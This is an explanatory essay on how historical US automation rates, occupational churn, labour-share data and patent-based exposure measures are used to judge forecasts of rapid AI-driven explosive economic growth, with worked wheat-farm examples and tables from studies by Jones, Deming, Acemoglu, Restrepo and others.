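# Historical Task Automation Rates as a Check on Claims of Rapid AI Takeoff

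## How a past rate of automation is used to judge a takeoff claim

Machines have been taking over human work in the United States for more than a century, and economists have measured the pace of this automation in several ways. Some now use those measurements to judge the forecast that artificial intelligence will soon do most human work and raise economic growth to many times its usual rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calls growth explosive when the world's real output in a year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent, a comparison that excludes rebounds after disasters. Looser definitions start at about 20 per cent. A rapid takeoff is a move to explosive growth, or to machines doing nearly all tasks, within years rather than decades.

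US income per person, by comparison, has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Income doubles in 35 years at that rate, but in under three years at 30 per cent.

### The argument

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, sets out most of the sceptical case under the label "business as usual". In full it runs roughly like this:

1. Machines have been taking over human work for 150 years, by way of engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet.
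2. They did so at a fairly steady pace.
3. US income per person grew about 2 per cent a year throughout, with no speed-up after any of these inventions.
4. A forecast of explosive growth is therefore a forecast of a break with the record, and whoever makes it owes an account of what will be different this time.

The growth figure has the best evidence behind it, and there is less evidence for the steady pace of automation. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines have taken over about 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950, but they had to reconstruct that rate using a language model, and they call the measurement "heroic".

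The 150 years of 2 per cent growth could also mean either that big inventions do little to the growth rate or that growth would have slowed without them. In the second case, AI may be the next invention that keeps growth steady, a possibility Jones mentions and calls pessimistic. The steady growth is also weak evidence that breaks in the trend do not happen, because the series begins in 1870, after the last great break. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) quotes a review by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek in which the Industrial Revolution lifted world growth from near zero to over 2 per cent a year. The paper lists a similar permanent rise as one of four things AI might do to growth, along with a fall, an endless acceleration, and infinite output in finite time.

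In *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, Rinehart (2024) quotes the economist Matt Clancy's calculation that ten years of 20 per cent growth would bring about as much progress as ninety years of 2 per cent growth, enough to go from covered wagons to rockets. Rinehart finds this unbelievable. Clancy concludes more mildly that growth models become unreliable so far outside the experience they were built to explain, which counts equally against confident predictions that explosive growth will or won't happen. Jones does not say "no" either, and thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate, but slowly.

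### The terms, on a wheat farm

In 1820, producing an acre of wheat in the United States took fifty to sixty hours of labour and yielded about twenty bushels, according to Historical Statistics of the United States (2006). The farmer walked behind a plough, dragged a bundle of brush over the soil as a harrow, scattered seed by hand, cut the crop with a sickle and beat out the grain with a flail.

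Each of these five pieces of work is a **task**, a unit of work needed for production that a person or a machine could do. The farmer's job is all five together. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed over time, so "till the soil" stays on it whether the farmer uses a hoe, an ox and plough or a satellite-guided tractor. A new method counts as a better way of doing an old task.

**Automation** is the switch of a task from labour to capital (machines or software). A farm automates threshing when it replaces the flail with a threshing machine. A sharper sickle does not automate reaping, because a person still does the work. If the farm already has a threshing machine, buying a faster one is not automation either, because a machine was already doing the task.

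The **automated share**, written β, is the fraction of all tasks that machines do. With threshing alone automated, β is one fifth. The **automation rate**, written x, is the fraction of the tasks still in human hands that machines take over in a year:

x = (yearly increase in β) / (1 − β)

Suppose the farm buys a mechanical reaper ten years after the thresher. β rises from 20 to 40 per cent, or 2 points a year. People now do three tasks instead of four, so x averages about 2.9 per cent a year. The difference between the two rates matters because a constant x raises β by less each year as fewer human tasks remain.

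**Exposure** is a rating of how far a technology could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The usual method, which Imas describes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, is to split each job into tasks with a list such as O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves, then work out what share of those tasks AI can do. A rater in 1895 might have marked ploughing as exposed because self-propelled steam engines existed. But β had not moved, because most farmers could not use these engines. They weighed over 30,000 pounds, could explode, and sank into all but the driest soils, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*.

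Growth in **total factor productivity** (TFP) is the output growth left over after subtracting what growth in labour and capital explains. Suppose a farm's wheat harvest rises 3 per cent in a year, with 4 per cent more machinery and the same hours of work. Half of the farm's income goes to the owners of the machinery (the **capital share**) and half to workers (the **labour share**). The extra machinery explains 2 points of the growth (half of 4), and the remaining point is TFP growth.

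That leaves the **elasticity of substitution**, written σ, which is how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. On a farm the answer is "not very": no amount of threshing makes up for a field that nobody sowed. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and the tasks that improve slowly hold back the total. Economists call these tasks **weak links**. With σ at one half and five equally important tasks, output follows a simple formula:

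Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ + 1/Y₄ + 1/Y₅)

If each task runs at 10, output is 2. If the farm then gets a thresher of unlimited speed and the other four tasks stay the same, the threshing term drops to zero and output rises to 2.5. That 25 per cent gain is the most that better threshing alone can add. Much of the dispute over AI and growth is about the value of σ, because if σ were one or higher, the same thresher would make output infinite.

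### Capability, adoption and growth

AI could break with the past in what it can do (which exposure scores estimate), in how fast firms hand tasks to it (the automation rate), or in how fast output grows (TFP and income statistics). A jump in one may not lead to a jump in the next.

Adoption often lags well behind capability. Rinehart's examples include electric power, which started in the 1890s, overtook steam around 1920 and fully replaced it only in the 1940s, and automatic telephone exchanges, which took nearly a century to displace hand-operated switchboards. The tractor, which spread across American farms between 1910 and 1960, is the case economists have studied most carefully. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, can explain the delay without assuming that farmers were stubborn or ill-informed. In their account, waiting made sense because tractors kept getting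 better, and horses remained worth keeping until wages rose. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, dispute that the change was so slow. They treat it as a problem of replacing existing capital, and on that view farmers shifted far more rapidly than most accounts suggest.

If either account is right, technologies don't spread at a fixed speed. The lag depends on the technology's quality, on wages, and on what buyers already own. Software that is good and cheap from the start, and that buyers can adopt without waiting for what they own to wear out, could spread faster than the tractor did. The past lags are still a reason to doubt that it will spread immediately.

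Adoption can jump without raising growth for long. If every farm bought the unlimited thresher in the same year, output would rise 25 per cent that year and then level off. Erdil and Besiroglu distinguish this kind of one-time gain, a level effect, from a growth effect, which lasts. If farms bought the thresher gradually over twenty years, the same gain would add about 1.1 per cent a year, which would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation in harvests. They point out that a large enough level effect, concentrated in a few years, could still push growth above the 30 per cent threshold for a while.

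Jones and Tonetti add a less obvious reason. A farmer switches to the thresher when it becomes as cheap as men with flails, so the switch itself does not change his costs. The gain comes later, because threshers improve faster than men do. This argument holds only if machines improve smoothly. A machine that suddenly became available at a tenth of the cost of labour would bring much of its gain immediately, which is closer to what believers in a rapid takeoff expect.

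Computing is the standard example of a major technological advance that did not change the rate of economic growth. Nordhaus estimates in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. He argues that this need not affect total growth, since "the economy does not run on bits alone" and production also takes labour, energy and materials. Conversable Economist asks in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) whether anyone who knew in 1970 that computing power was about to become 100 million times cheaper would have predicted another half-century of 2 per cent growth.

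Generative AI may be repeating the pattern. In two surveys included in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, the share of people using it for work is rising towards half, but in another, use has fallen. The Lab found no break in output or productivity growth as of July 2026. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, however, Imas took a large upward revision to the figures in early 2026 as a sign that the gains had begun to arrive.

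A claim of rapid takeoff predicts that machines will become able to do nearly all tasks, including physical ones, within years, that firms will hand those tasks over at a pace with no precedent in the measured record, and that output growth will reach 20 or 30 per cent a year. The prediction about capability could be right even if the one about growth is wrong by decades. For machines to take nine tenths of the remaining human tasks in ten years, x would have to average 23 per cent a year, more than ten times the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate for the past. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, and attributes the gap between this forecast and Jones's much slower scenarios to automation happening earlier.

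### A limit or a test

The record of past automation can serve as a limit on future growth or as a test of whether a break from the past trend has begun. These two uses are easy to confuse, but they need different assumptions.

An economist can estimate a limit on how fast output could rise by putting the measured rate of past automation into a growth model with σ below one, assuming that something like that rate will continue. The result is only as good as the assumption that AI resembles earlier machines, which people who expect a takeoff deny. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that there is nothing particularly "AI" about Jones and Tonetti's model, and that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised its building blocks. That is a fair objection to using the past rate, but it counts less against the idea of weak links, which applies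 to any machine as long as some essential tasks stay with people.

Testing a takeoff claim requires only a baseline and a data series that should change if a break from past trends has begun. Nordhaus proposed a set of such tests, hoping to keep "a running scoreboard", and concluded that the singularity, his word for runaway growth driven by computing, was not near. The economist Robin Hanson similarly argues in Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* that a revolution in automation should change how much automation there is, how fast it proceeds and which kinds of jobs it reaches, so researchers can look for those changes.

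A test is limited to the period it covers. A farmer who counted horses in 1909 and concluded that tractors were not replacing them would have been right, but the count would have given him no information about 1930.

The choice of baseline also matters. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve series, including output growth, interest rates, the capital share and electricity generation. For each series, the Lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates the range of values that chance would produce if the series had stayed at its 2010 level. It counts a recent reading at or above the 95th percentile of that range as strong evidence of transformation. In July 2026, the growth rates of output, total factor productivity and labour productivity were all neutral, while the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets both counted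 as strong evidence. But both shares had been rising for years, and the Lab deliberately counts the persistence of an old trend as evidence, so neither result is evidence of a sharp departure from the earlier trend.

The measurements in the following sections draw on quite different data:

- Studies of occupational churn track how much the distribution of workers across occupations changes from one period to the next, and Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) do related work on which occupations new technologies favour.
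- Other economists infer automation from the labour share, since, as Restrepo explains in a review of the field, a machine that takes over a task displaces the workers who did it.
- Hanson and his co-author Keller Scholl compare ratings of how automated 832 occupations were between 1999 and 2019.
- Exposure scores, combined with estimates of cost savings, give a forecast of AI's effect on growth over ten years.
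- Jones and Tonetti list the tasks an industry needs and estimate, decade by decade, which of them machines did.
- Employment data since the release of ChatGPT allow a comparison of jobs that are more and less exposed to AI.

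## Changes in the mix of American jobs since the nineteenth century

Farmers and farm labourers fell from 41 per cent of American workers in 1880 to 6 per cent in 1960, according to *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024). The paper compares the speed of this shift with that of changes in American work during the computer age, using a measure called churn, which is a single number for how much the mix of jobs changes in a decade.

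### How churn works

The data come from the US census for 1880 to 2000, except 1890, and after that from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey. Deming and colleagues sort workers aged 18 to 64 into 20 broad occupation groups and calculate each group's share of total employment. Churn over a decade is the sum of the changes in those shares, ignoring whether each change is up or down:

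churn = |change in group 1's share| + |change in group 2's share| + … + |change in group 20's share|

Here is the calculation for an invented economy with only three occupations:

| Occupation | Share at start | Share ten years later | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 40% | 36% | 4 points |
| Factory work | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Office work | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| **Churn** | | | **8 points, or 0.08** |

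The sum counts each shift twice, as a loss for one group and a gain for another, so churn of 0.08 means that at least 4 per cent of workers would have to switch groups to turn the old mix into the new one. Far more people may have changed jobs, because moves in opposite directions cancel out. Between 2012 and 2022, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 per cent of US employment, which adds 1.7 points to the total, and business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 per cent, which adds 1.4.

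Measured churn in the job mix depends on how finely the economist divides occupations into groups. Blue-collar work made up about 40 per cent of American jobs in both 1880 and 1960, but jobs shifted within that group. Between 1940 and 1970, transport jobs fell from 15 to 8 per cent of employment as cars displaced the railways, while construction and repair jobs grew rapidly. Splitting a group in two can raise measured churn but never lower it, so values from studies with different groupings aren't comparable.

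### Turbulence before 1970, calm after 1990

The most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell another 13 percentage points, railway jobs disappeared, and office and professional work expanded. Churn then fell, and the 1990s and 2010s were among the calmest decades since 1880, with the 2000s close behind. Even the largest shifts look modest as a share of the workforce. Every bar on the chart in the working-paper version, *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), is below 0.25, which corresponds to a net move of less than one worker in eight.

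Deming and colleagues also report that the job mix changed more in the late nineteenth century than in any decade of the digital era. This finding is weaker than it sounds because they have no data for 1890, so they compare a twenty-year period, 1880 to 1900, with single decades. Farming's share fell by nearly 8 points over those twenty years, so churn was at least about 0.16, counting the matching gains. Divided evenly, that gives between 0.08 and 0.125 per decade, which may or may not exceed the rate in the 1980s. They acknowledge that the gap in the data may overstate the pace, but add that leaving a farm usually meant moving to a city, a disruption that churn doesn't measure. That is a good point about hardship, but it doesn't make the comparison of speeds more reliable. The case for 1940 to 1970 doesn't have this problem, since the census covers each of those decades separately.

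A second index also shows less churn in recent years. It comes from *False Alarmism* (2017), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that argues for faster innovation. The index adds the jobs gained in growing occupations to the jobs lost in shrinking ones, then divides by total employment at the start of the period. On this measure, churn was over 50 per cent in the two decades from 1850 to 1870 and about 10 per cent in the fifteen years to 2015. Because the index counts jobs rather than shares of employment, a growing workforce can raise it even when the mix of jobs stays the same. Deming and colleagues prefer shares partly for that reason, and they still find low churn in recent decades.

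Churn has since risen, perhaps temporarily. From 2010 to 2019 it was lower than in almost any decade since the 1880s, but when Deming and colleagues extend the period to 2022, it is higher than in any decade since the 1970s. Data from a different survey, which runs to 2024, show slightly higher churn still. Part of the rise comes from measuring longer periods, since a steady drift adds up to more over twelve or fourteen years than over nine, and part comes from the pandemic.

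Deming and colleagues saw a possible early effect of AI in retail. The United States had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, although total employment grew by more than 19 million. Output per hour in retail had recently been growing at 4 to 5 per cent a year, about twice the average for all sectors. Online retailers had been using AI to set prices, recommend products and stock warehouses since the mid-2010s. Deming and colleagues thought it was too early to see any effect of ChatGPT, and they left open whether the higher churn would last. Other researchers have since applied the same kind of index to the months after ChatGPT's release.

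### Churn without automation, and automation without churn

Many things besides machines change the mix of jobs, and all of them can add to churn. The number of American child-care workers nearly doubled between 1990 and 2010, which ITIF attributes partly to an increase in families where both parents work. An ageing population needs more nurses. Employers moved some routine software work abroad in the 2000s, which slowed the growth of computer jobs at home. Deming and colleagues name mass immigration, the entry of women into paid work and longer schooling as other large changes of the period, but don't try to separate the effects of these from those of technology.

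Machines can also take over much of the work in an occupation without changing the mix of jobs. A farmer who buys a threshing machine still counts as a farmer. ITIF recounts that the Otis company developed the self-service lift in the 1920s, yet the number of lift operators kept growing, to 114,473 in 1950, and fell to almost nothing only by 1990. An economist looking at employment shares in 1950 would have thought the occupation healthy, even though the technology that eventually eliminated it was already more than 20 years old.

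Most of the change in American work may have happened within occupations. *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2019) analysed the wording of 7.8 million newspaper job advertisements and found that 88 per cent of the change in the tasks they described between 1950 and 2000 took place within job titles. The advertisements come from three big-city newspapers, and a change in tasks need not be automation. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, an index built on employment shares misses most of the change in work over those fifty years. The ratings of 832 occupations between 1999 and 2019 are one attempt to measure change within occupations.

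The low churn since 1990 is good evidence that Americans moved between broad kinds of work more slowly than their grandparents did, but poor evidence that machines were taking over tasks more slowly.

### Matching patents to tasks

To find out how much of the change was due to technology, a researcher needs a measure of technology that doesn't come from the employment figures themselves. Liu, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, build one from patents, in four steps:

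1. A language model condenses each patent granted between 1836 and 2024 into a short description of what was new.
2. Another model, with access to web search, lists the tasks of every census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010, about fourteen tasks per occupation.
3. Software turns both sets of texts into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. A task is exposed to a patent if the match between them is among the closest 5 per cent.
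4. A task's exposure is the fraction of the period's patents that match it. An occupation's *mean exposure* is the average over its tasks, and its *concentration* is the variance, or how unevenly the exposure falls on them.

Most of the matches they report make sense. The refrigerator is matched with ice dealers, and the automatic telephone exchange with operators. Others are wrong. The closest occupation to a spindle for mechanical cotton pickers is textile weavers, although the people these machines replaced worked in the fields. A match also needn't mean replacement, since a calculating machine matches the work of accountants, whom it probably helped.

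Liu and colleagues then compare occupations within the same period. An occupation with mean exposure one standard deviation (a typical gap from the average) higher had employment growth 11 to 13 percentage points lower over the next ten years, and 21 to 24 points lower over twenty. Among occupations with the same mean exposure, those with concentration one standard deviation higher had employment growth 6 or 7 points higher over a decade.

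Inventors might be drawn to occupations where workers are already becoming scarce, in which case the scarcity would be causing the patenting. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues repeat the estimate using only the patenting that could be predicted from earlier breakthroughs in other fields, and they get nearly the same results.

The paper's explanation for the effect of concentration is that when a machine takes over some of a job's tasks, workers put their time into the rest and become more productive at them. The economist Christina Patterson offers a less encouraging explanation in a comment published with the paper. She asked a language model to list the tasks of a 1920s telephone operator. The list had twelve, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers, and most were parts of one task, connecting calls. An invention that eliminated this core task would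 match many items on the list, so its effect would look spread across many tasks, while the effect of one that changed only a minor duty would look concentrated. The estimate may therefore show only that jobs survive when machines don't replace their core task. Weighting the tasks by importance, as Patterson suggests, would help show which explanation is right. The answer matters for predicting whether workers will adapt to AI by moving to their remaining tasks.

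The two measures of exposure to technology account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in ten-year employment growth among individual occupations. They explain more of the differences between broad groups. From 1910 to 2020, employment grew 3.1 percentage points a year faster in the fifth of jobs with the most educated workers than in the fifth with the least educated, and the patent measures explain 1.1 points of that gap, or about a third. The explained share rises from 27 per cent in 1910–1960 to 47 per cent in 1980–2020. If the same shares apply to churn as a whole, more than half of it comes from something other than the technologies in the patents.

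### Limits of the patent record

This method measures an occupation's exposure as a fraction of the period's patents, which matters for judging a rapid takeoff. If inventors suddenly produced ten times as many patents of every kind, every occupation's exposure would stay the same. Liu and colleagues say that they measure the direction of technology, not its intensity. They partly address this by estimating the employment effects separately for each period, and the effects are largest in 1910–1940.

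That timing doesn't match the churn index, which peaks after 1940. The delayed effects of patents could explain the mismatch. Liu and colleagues find that the effect of a single decade's patents grows for about fifty years before leveling off.

The period from 1880 to 1920 is also a problem, because the estimated effects are barely distinguishable from zero in the years when, on Deming and colleagues' account, steam power and mechanisation were transforming work. Liu and colleagues suggest several reasons: census job titles were inconsistent, immigrants were filling the factories, railways were opening new markets, and the machines of the time may have helped workers more than they replaced them. Any of these could be true, but with estimates this close to zero, the patent record can't confirm that technology drove the churn of the late nineteenth century.

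Lastly, all the estimates are relative, because the calculation removes anything that affects every occupation equally in a given period. It can show that telephone operators declined relative to accountants, but it can't detect a technology that cut the demand for all workers by the same proportion.

### Scenarios for AI

For most of the past century, technology favoured educated, well-paid workers. Liu and colleagues expect AI to do the opposite, because it takes over cognitive tasks, while earlier machines mostly took over manual ones.

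Their main scenario assumes that AI can do any cognitive task that requires less than a year of preparation, and that tasks requiring one to five years are half exposed. The cost of AI then falls by 14 per cent a year for ten years, as the cost of computer hardware did between 1984 and 2015. The elasticity of substitution between the tasks in a job is one half, as on the wheat farm. An alternative scenario replaces the preparation rule with a published set of exposure ratings for generative AI. The table gives the predicted difference in employment growth, in per cent a year. "Manual jobs" are those in production, transport and construction.

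| Comparison | Main scenario | With published ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Most educated fifth of jobs against least educated | −0.65 | −1.21 |
| Managers against manual jobs | −0.59 | −1.05 |
| Sales and professionals against manual jobs | −0.29 | −0.82 |
| Clerks and technicians against manual jobs | −0.85 | −1.12 |
| Most female fifth of jobs against most male | −0.53 | −0.56 |

In the main scenario, the most educated jobs lose about 6 per cent relative to the least educated over a decade. Technology favoured educated jobs by 1.1 points a year over the past century, so this would reverse the trend at a little over half the speed. Jobs in the middle of the education range shrink most.

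The reversal depends on AI remaining limited to desk work. William Kerr, the other published commentator, points to heavy investment in combining AI with robots and thinks that once robots are included, "all bets are off" about which occupations are most threatened. The model also leaves out new tasks that AI might create.

The scenarios are not evidence against a rapid takeoff, because Liu and colleagues assumed the speed of AI's progress. They set it to the historical rate for computer hardware and asked who would gain and lose. Someone who expects AI to improve much faster could accept the model and change only that number. The results are again relative, so a scenario in which educated jobs fall behind by 0.65 per cent a year is compatible with total employment rising, falling or collapsing.

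### Did the fastest decades bring faster growth?

On Jones's figures, US income per person grew at about 2 per cent a year as workers left the farms, as the job mix changed rapidly between 1940 and 1970, and as it changed more slowly after 1990. The record therefore gives little support for a link between faster churn in the job mix and faster growth. Estimating a limit on growth from the highest churn an economy can manage would require such a link.

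Occupational churn and productivity growth may be weakly linked when both are low. ITIF observed in 2017 that the lowest churn on record had coincided with the slowest productivity growth in 75 years, and it attributes both to too little innovation. Even if that is right, growth has varied only slightly around a steady average, so the record can't show how much churn to expect if growth reached 20 or 30 per cent.

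Farming suggests why fast automation can coexist with ordinary economic growth. Steam-powered threshing, which American farmers took up from the 1860s, made that task more than a hundred times as productive, according to Deming and colleagues. Yet farming's share of employment kept falling by only about 4 percentage points a decade, because threshing was one task among several and the others limited the harvest. People also want only so much food. As farmers became more productive, Americans spent a smaller share of their income on food, and workers left for other industries. Manufacturing also lost jobs after 1970, while its productivity rose faster than in the rest of the economy. These shifts move people out of the industries where machines are improving fastest. More of the economy then consists of work that machines have not sped up much, and overall growth stays ordinary.

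A return to the churn of the 1950s would not by itself be a sign of takeoff, because there was no takeoff in the 1950s. Low churn would not rule out a takeoff either. If AI took over half the tasks in every occupation at the same time, output could rise a great deal while each occupation kept its share of workers, and churn would be zero. Churn would also be zero if half the jobs in every group vanished, because it is calculated from each group's share of the people still working.

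Churn is more useful for checking forecasts about jobs. Farming lost 20 to 25 per cent of its employment share per decade, and blue-collar production work has declined at about the same pace since 1970. A forecast that AI will remove most office jobs within ten years therefore implies a decline several times faster than the major occupational declines of the past.

Deming and colleagues go further and conclude that even if AI does disrupt the labour market, its effects "will unfold over many decades". They extrapolate from a few technologies, chiefly steam, electricity and computers, so their conclusion holds only if AI spreads as those technologies did.

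The mix of jobs can change before one generation retires and another chooses different careers. Liu and colleagues followed age groups from one census to the next and found that exposed occupations lost people who already worked in them. Over ten years, one standard deviation more exposure lowered employment growth by about 7 points among workers who began the decade aged 26 to 45, and by about 11 points among those aged 46 to 65. Some of the older workers may have stopped working altogether.

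## Automation inferred from labour's share of income

Automation that spread evenly across occupations would not show up in churn, but it would probably lower workers' share of income, because firms would pay the owners of machines for work that people used to do. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses changes in that share to estimate how fast American workers lost tasks to machines between 1947 and 2017, and how fast new tasks gave them other work.

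### From wage shares to tasks

Suppose people do all five tasks on the wheat farm, and each task accounts for a fifth of the farm's costs. Labour's share is then 100 per cent. A threshing machine lowers it to 80 per cent, because the money for threshing now goes to the machine's owner. If buyers then start paying extra for graded grain and the farm hires someone to grade it, people do five of the six tasks, and labour's share rises to 83 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of existing tasks *displacement* and the gain from new ones *reinstatement*.

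Labour's share of income in the whole economy is a poor guide to automation, because it also changes when people spend more on labour-intensive industries. Between 1980 and 2020, labour's share fell sharply in American manufacturing, retail and wholesale trade. Restrepo (2025) points out in *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape* that the national share fell less, because labour-intensive industries grew. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measure the share separately in about 60 industries.

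They also have to correct for wages and the cost of capital. The equal cost shares on the farm hold steady only if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is one. Below one, a task that becomes more expensive takes a larger share of costs, so a general rise in wages can raise labour's share although no task has changed hands. The correction subtracts this effect:

change in task content = % change in labour's share − (1 − σ) × (1 − labour's share) × % change in the relative cost of labour

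The relative cost of labour is the wage compared with the cost of capital, both adjusted for productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo set σ at 0.8. In an invented industry, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 57 per cent over ten years, a drop of 5 per cent, while the relative cost of labour rises 10 per cent. The correction is (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) × 10, or 0.8 per cent. Labour's task content has therefore fallen by 5.8 per cent, slightly more than its share of income.

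Nobody observes the productivity of labour and capital in each task, so that part of the correction rests on an assumption. An error in this assumption has little effect when σ is 0.8. If σ were 0.5, as on the wheat farm, the correction in the example would be 2 per cent, and the assumption would matter much more.

In the last step, Acemoglu and Restrepo average each industry's changes over five-year windows. They count a fall as displacement and a rise as reinstatement, then add up the industries, weighting each by its wages.

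### The pace before and after 1987

The results are yearly percentages of labour demand, which means the total wages that employers pay. A displacement rate of 0.70 means that the lost tasks would have cut total wages by 0.70 per cent a year if nothing else had changed.

| Period | Displacement | Reinstatement | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48 | +0.47 | −0.01 |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70 | +0.35 | −0.35 |

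In the forty years before 1987, new tasks for workers almost exactly offset the tasks lost to automation. After 1987, automation displaced workers from tasks nearly 50 per cent faster, especially in manufacturing, while the creation of new tasks slowed by a quarter. Over thirty years, the gap between the two reduced labour demand by about 10 per cent.

The faster displacement after 1987 is evidence against the second step of the business-as-usual argument, that machines took over human work at a fairly steady pace. But it weakens the sceptic's case less than it might seem to, because productivity grew more slowly in the same period. The change in displacement is also tiny next to the automation rate that a rapid takeoff would need, 23 per cent a year, which is more than thirty times the later displacement rate. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, but no plausible adjustment would close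 the gap.

Restrepo estimates that between 1980 and 2016 the average American worker lost 15 per cent of their initial tasks to computer-driven automation, or a little under half a per cent a year. Workers without a college education lost 25 per cent, while those with degrees lost few. Jones and Tonetti's rate of about 2 per cent a year is roughly four times Restrepo's average, so the size of the historical baseline depends heavily on the method.

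Restrepo calculates that automation raised TFP by only 4 per cent over the 36 years, or about 0.1 per cent a year, if it cut the cost of the automated tasks by 30 per cent. The calculation multiplies each group of workers' share of GDP by the fraction of its tasks that machines took over and the cost saving on those tasks. The estimated rise in GDP is larger, about 20 per cent. Restrepo concludes that "automating what we have can only take us so far" and that new products and ideas are the main source of TFP growth.

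Someone who expects a takeoff can accept this formula but dispute the inputs. AI might cut the cost of a job by 90 per cent, and it could automate far more tasks than industrial robots and payroll software did.

### New job titles since 1940

Acemoglu and Restrepo infer new tasks from rises in an industry's labour share. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2022) look for new work more directly, in the index that US Census Bureau staff use to classify the jobs people report.

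Respondents describe their job in their own words, and a coder looks up the description in an index of some 35,000 occupational titles. When several people report a job that fits none of the titles, the coder tells a manager, who adds it unless it is too obscure. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 to find new titles, excluding those that only reworded existing ones. They excluded "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already listed, but counted "clinical psychologist" as new in 1950 because it was a specialisation of "psychologist". Tattooers entered the index in 1950, fingernail technicians and artificial intelligence specialists in 2000, and sommeliers in 2010.

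"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that roughly 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The figure is 74 per cent for professionals and 46 per cent for production workers. A fixed task list like Jones and Tonetti's leaves out this new work.

The estimate is rough because the Census does not publish how many people hold each title. If 60 of an occupation's 100 titles are new and it employs a million people, Autor and colleagues assign 600,000 of them to new work. In the 1940 census, where the individual answers are available, the number of workers in new titles rose less than one for one with the share of titles that were new. That suggests the method overcounts, at least while titles are new. New work is also often close to old work. A solar photovoltaic electrician, a new title in 2018, is an electrician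 who knows about solar panels. The 60 per cent estimate is therefore not the fraction of workers doing something that nobody did in 1940.

Autor and colleagues then ask which inventions create new work and which destroy demand for old work. They match a patent to an occupation as *automation* if it resembles the tasks workers perform, and as *augmentation* if it resembles the occupation's titles, which mostly describe what the occupation produces. For example, an automatic mail-processing machine is matched to mail handlers as automation, and a method for strengthening fingernails is matched to beauty workers as augmentation. Occupations with many patents of one kind tend to have many of the other. Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new titles, but automation patents had no clear effect on new titles once augmentation was taken into account.

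The effects on employment also differ. The table shows how much an occupation's employment growth per decade changes with one standard deviation more exposure, based only on the patenting that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier.

| Type of patent | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | −3.2% | −8.6% |
| Augmentation | +4.0% | +5.3% |

The drag from automation thus rose from 0.32 to 0.86 per cent a year. This fits the faster displacement that Acemoglu and Restrepo found with quite different data. The evidence that reinstatement weakened is less consistent. Augmentation patents produced about a fifth fewer new titles after 1980, but their effect on employment did not shrink.

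Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are better suited to comparing occupations within a period than to comparing periods. The larger drag might mean that machines took over more tasks, or that a typical automation patent came to replace people more completely. Either way, the results of two independent methods are inconsistent with a constant pace, though the changes in pace are small compared with what a takeoff would involve.

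### Other reasons for a falling labour share

Rising markups are the most troublesome alternative explanation for the displacement that Acemoglu and Restrepo's method measures. If firms that charged 10 per cent above cost begin to charge 20 per cent, with the same workers and machines, labour's share of their revenue falls by about 8 per cent, and the method counts that fall as displacement. The fall is nearly as large as the net loss of tasks the method finds for 1987 to 2017, so a moderate rise in market power across the economy could account for much of the result.

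Trade can have a similar effect. A manufacturer that moves assembly to another country and keeps design and finance at home will show a lower labour share, although people still do the assembling. Imports also affect reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers. Autor and colleagues find that, from 1990 to 2018, occupations one standard deviation more exposed to Chinese competition gained about 18 per cent fewer new job titles. Trade may therefore account for some of the slower reinstatement after 1987.

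The measured labour share also depends on what counts as labour income. A farmer who owns a threshing machine earns a wage and a return on capital in a single payment, and the level of the share depends on how statisticians split it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives one official figure. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a Commerce Department figure, which divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income. Both are record lows, but combining the two series would create a false sudden drop.

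Restrepo deals with rival explanations by counting only an estimate of the part of each industry's fall in labour share that is associated with indicators of automation. The calculation assigns that part to the groups of workers who did routine tasks in the industry in 1980. This is clearly better than counting the whole decline, though it can still go wrong if the industries that automated most were also the ones where markups rose or production moved abroad. The more specific studies Restrepo describes make the link between automation and falling labour shares credible. Output rose while labour shares and employment fell in industries that adopted more robots, and in metalworking industries that took up computer-controlled machine tools after 1970.

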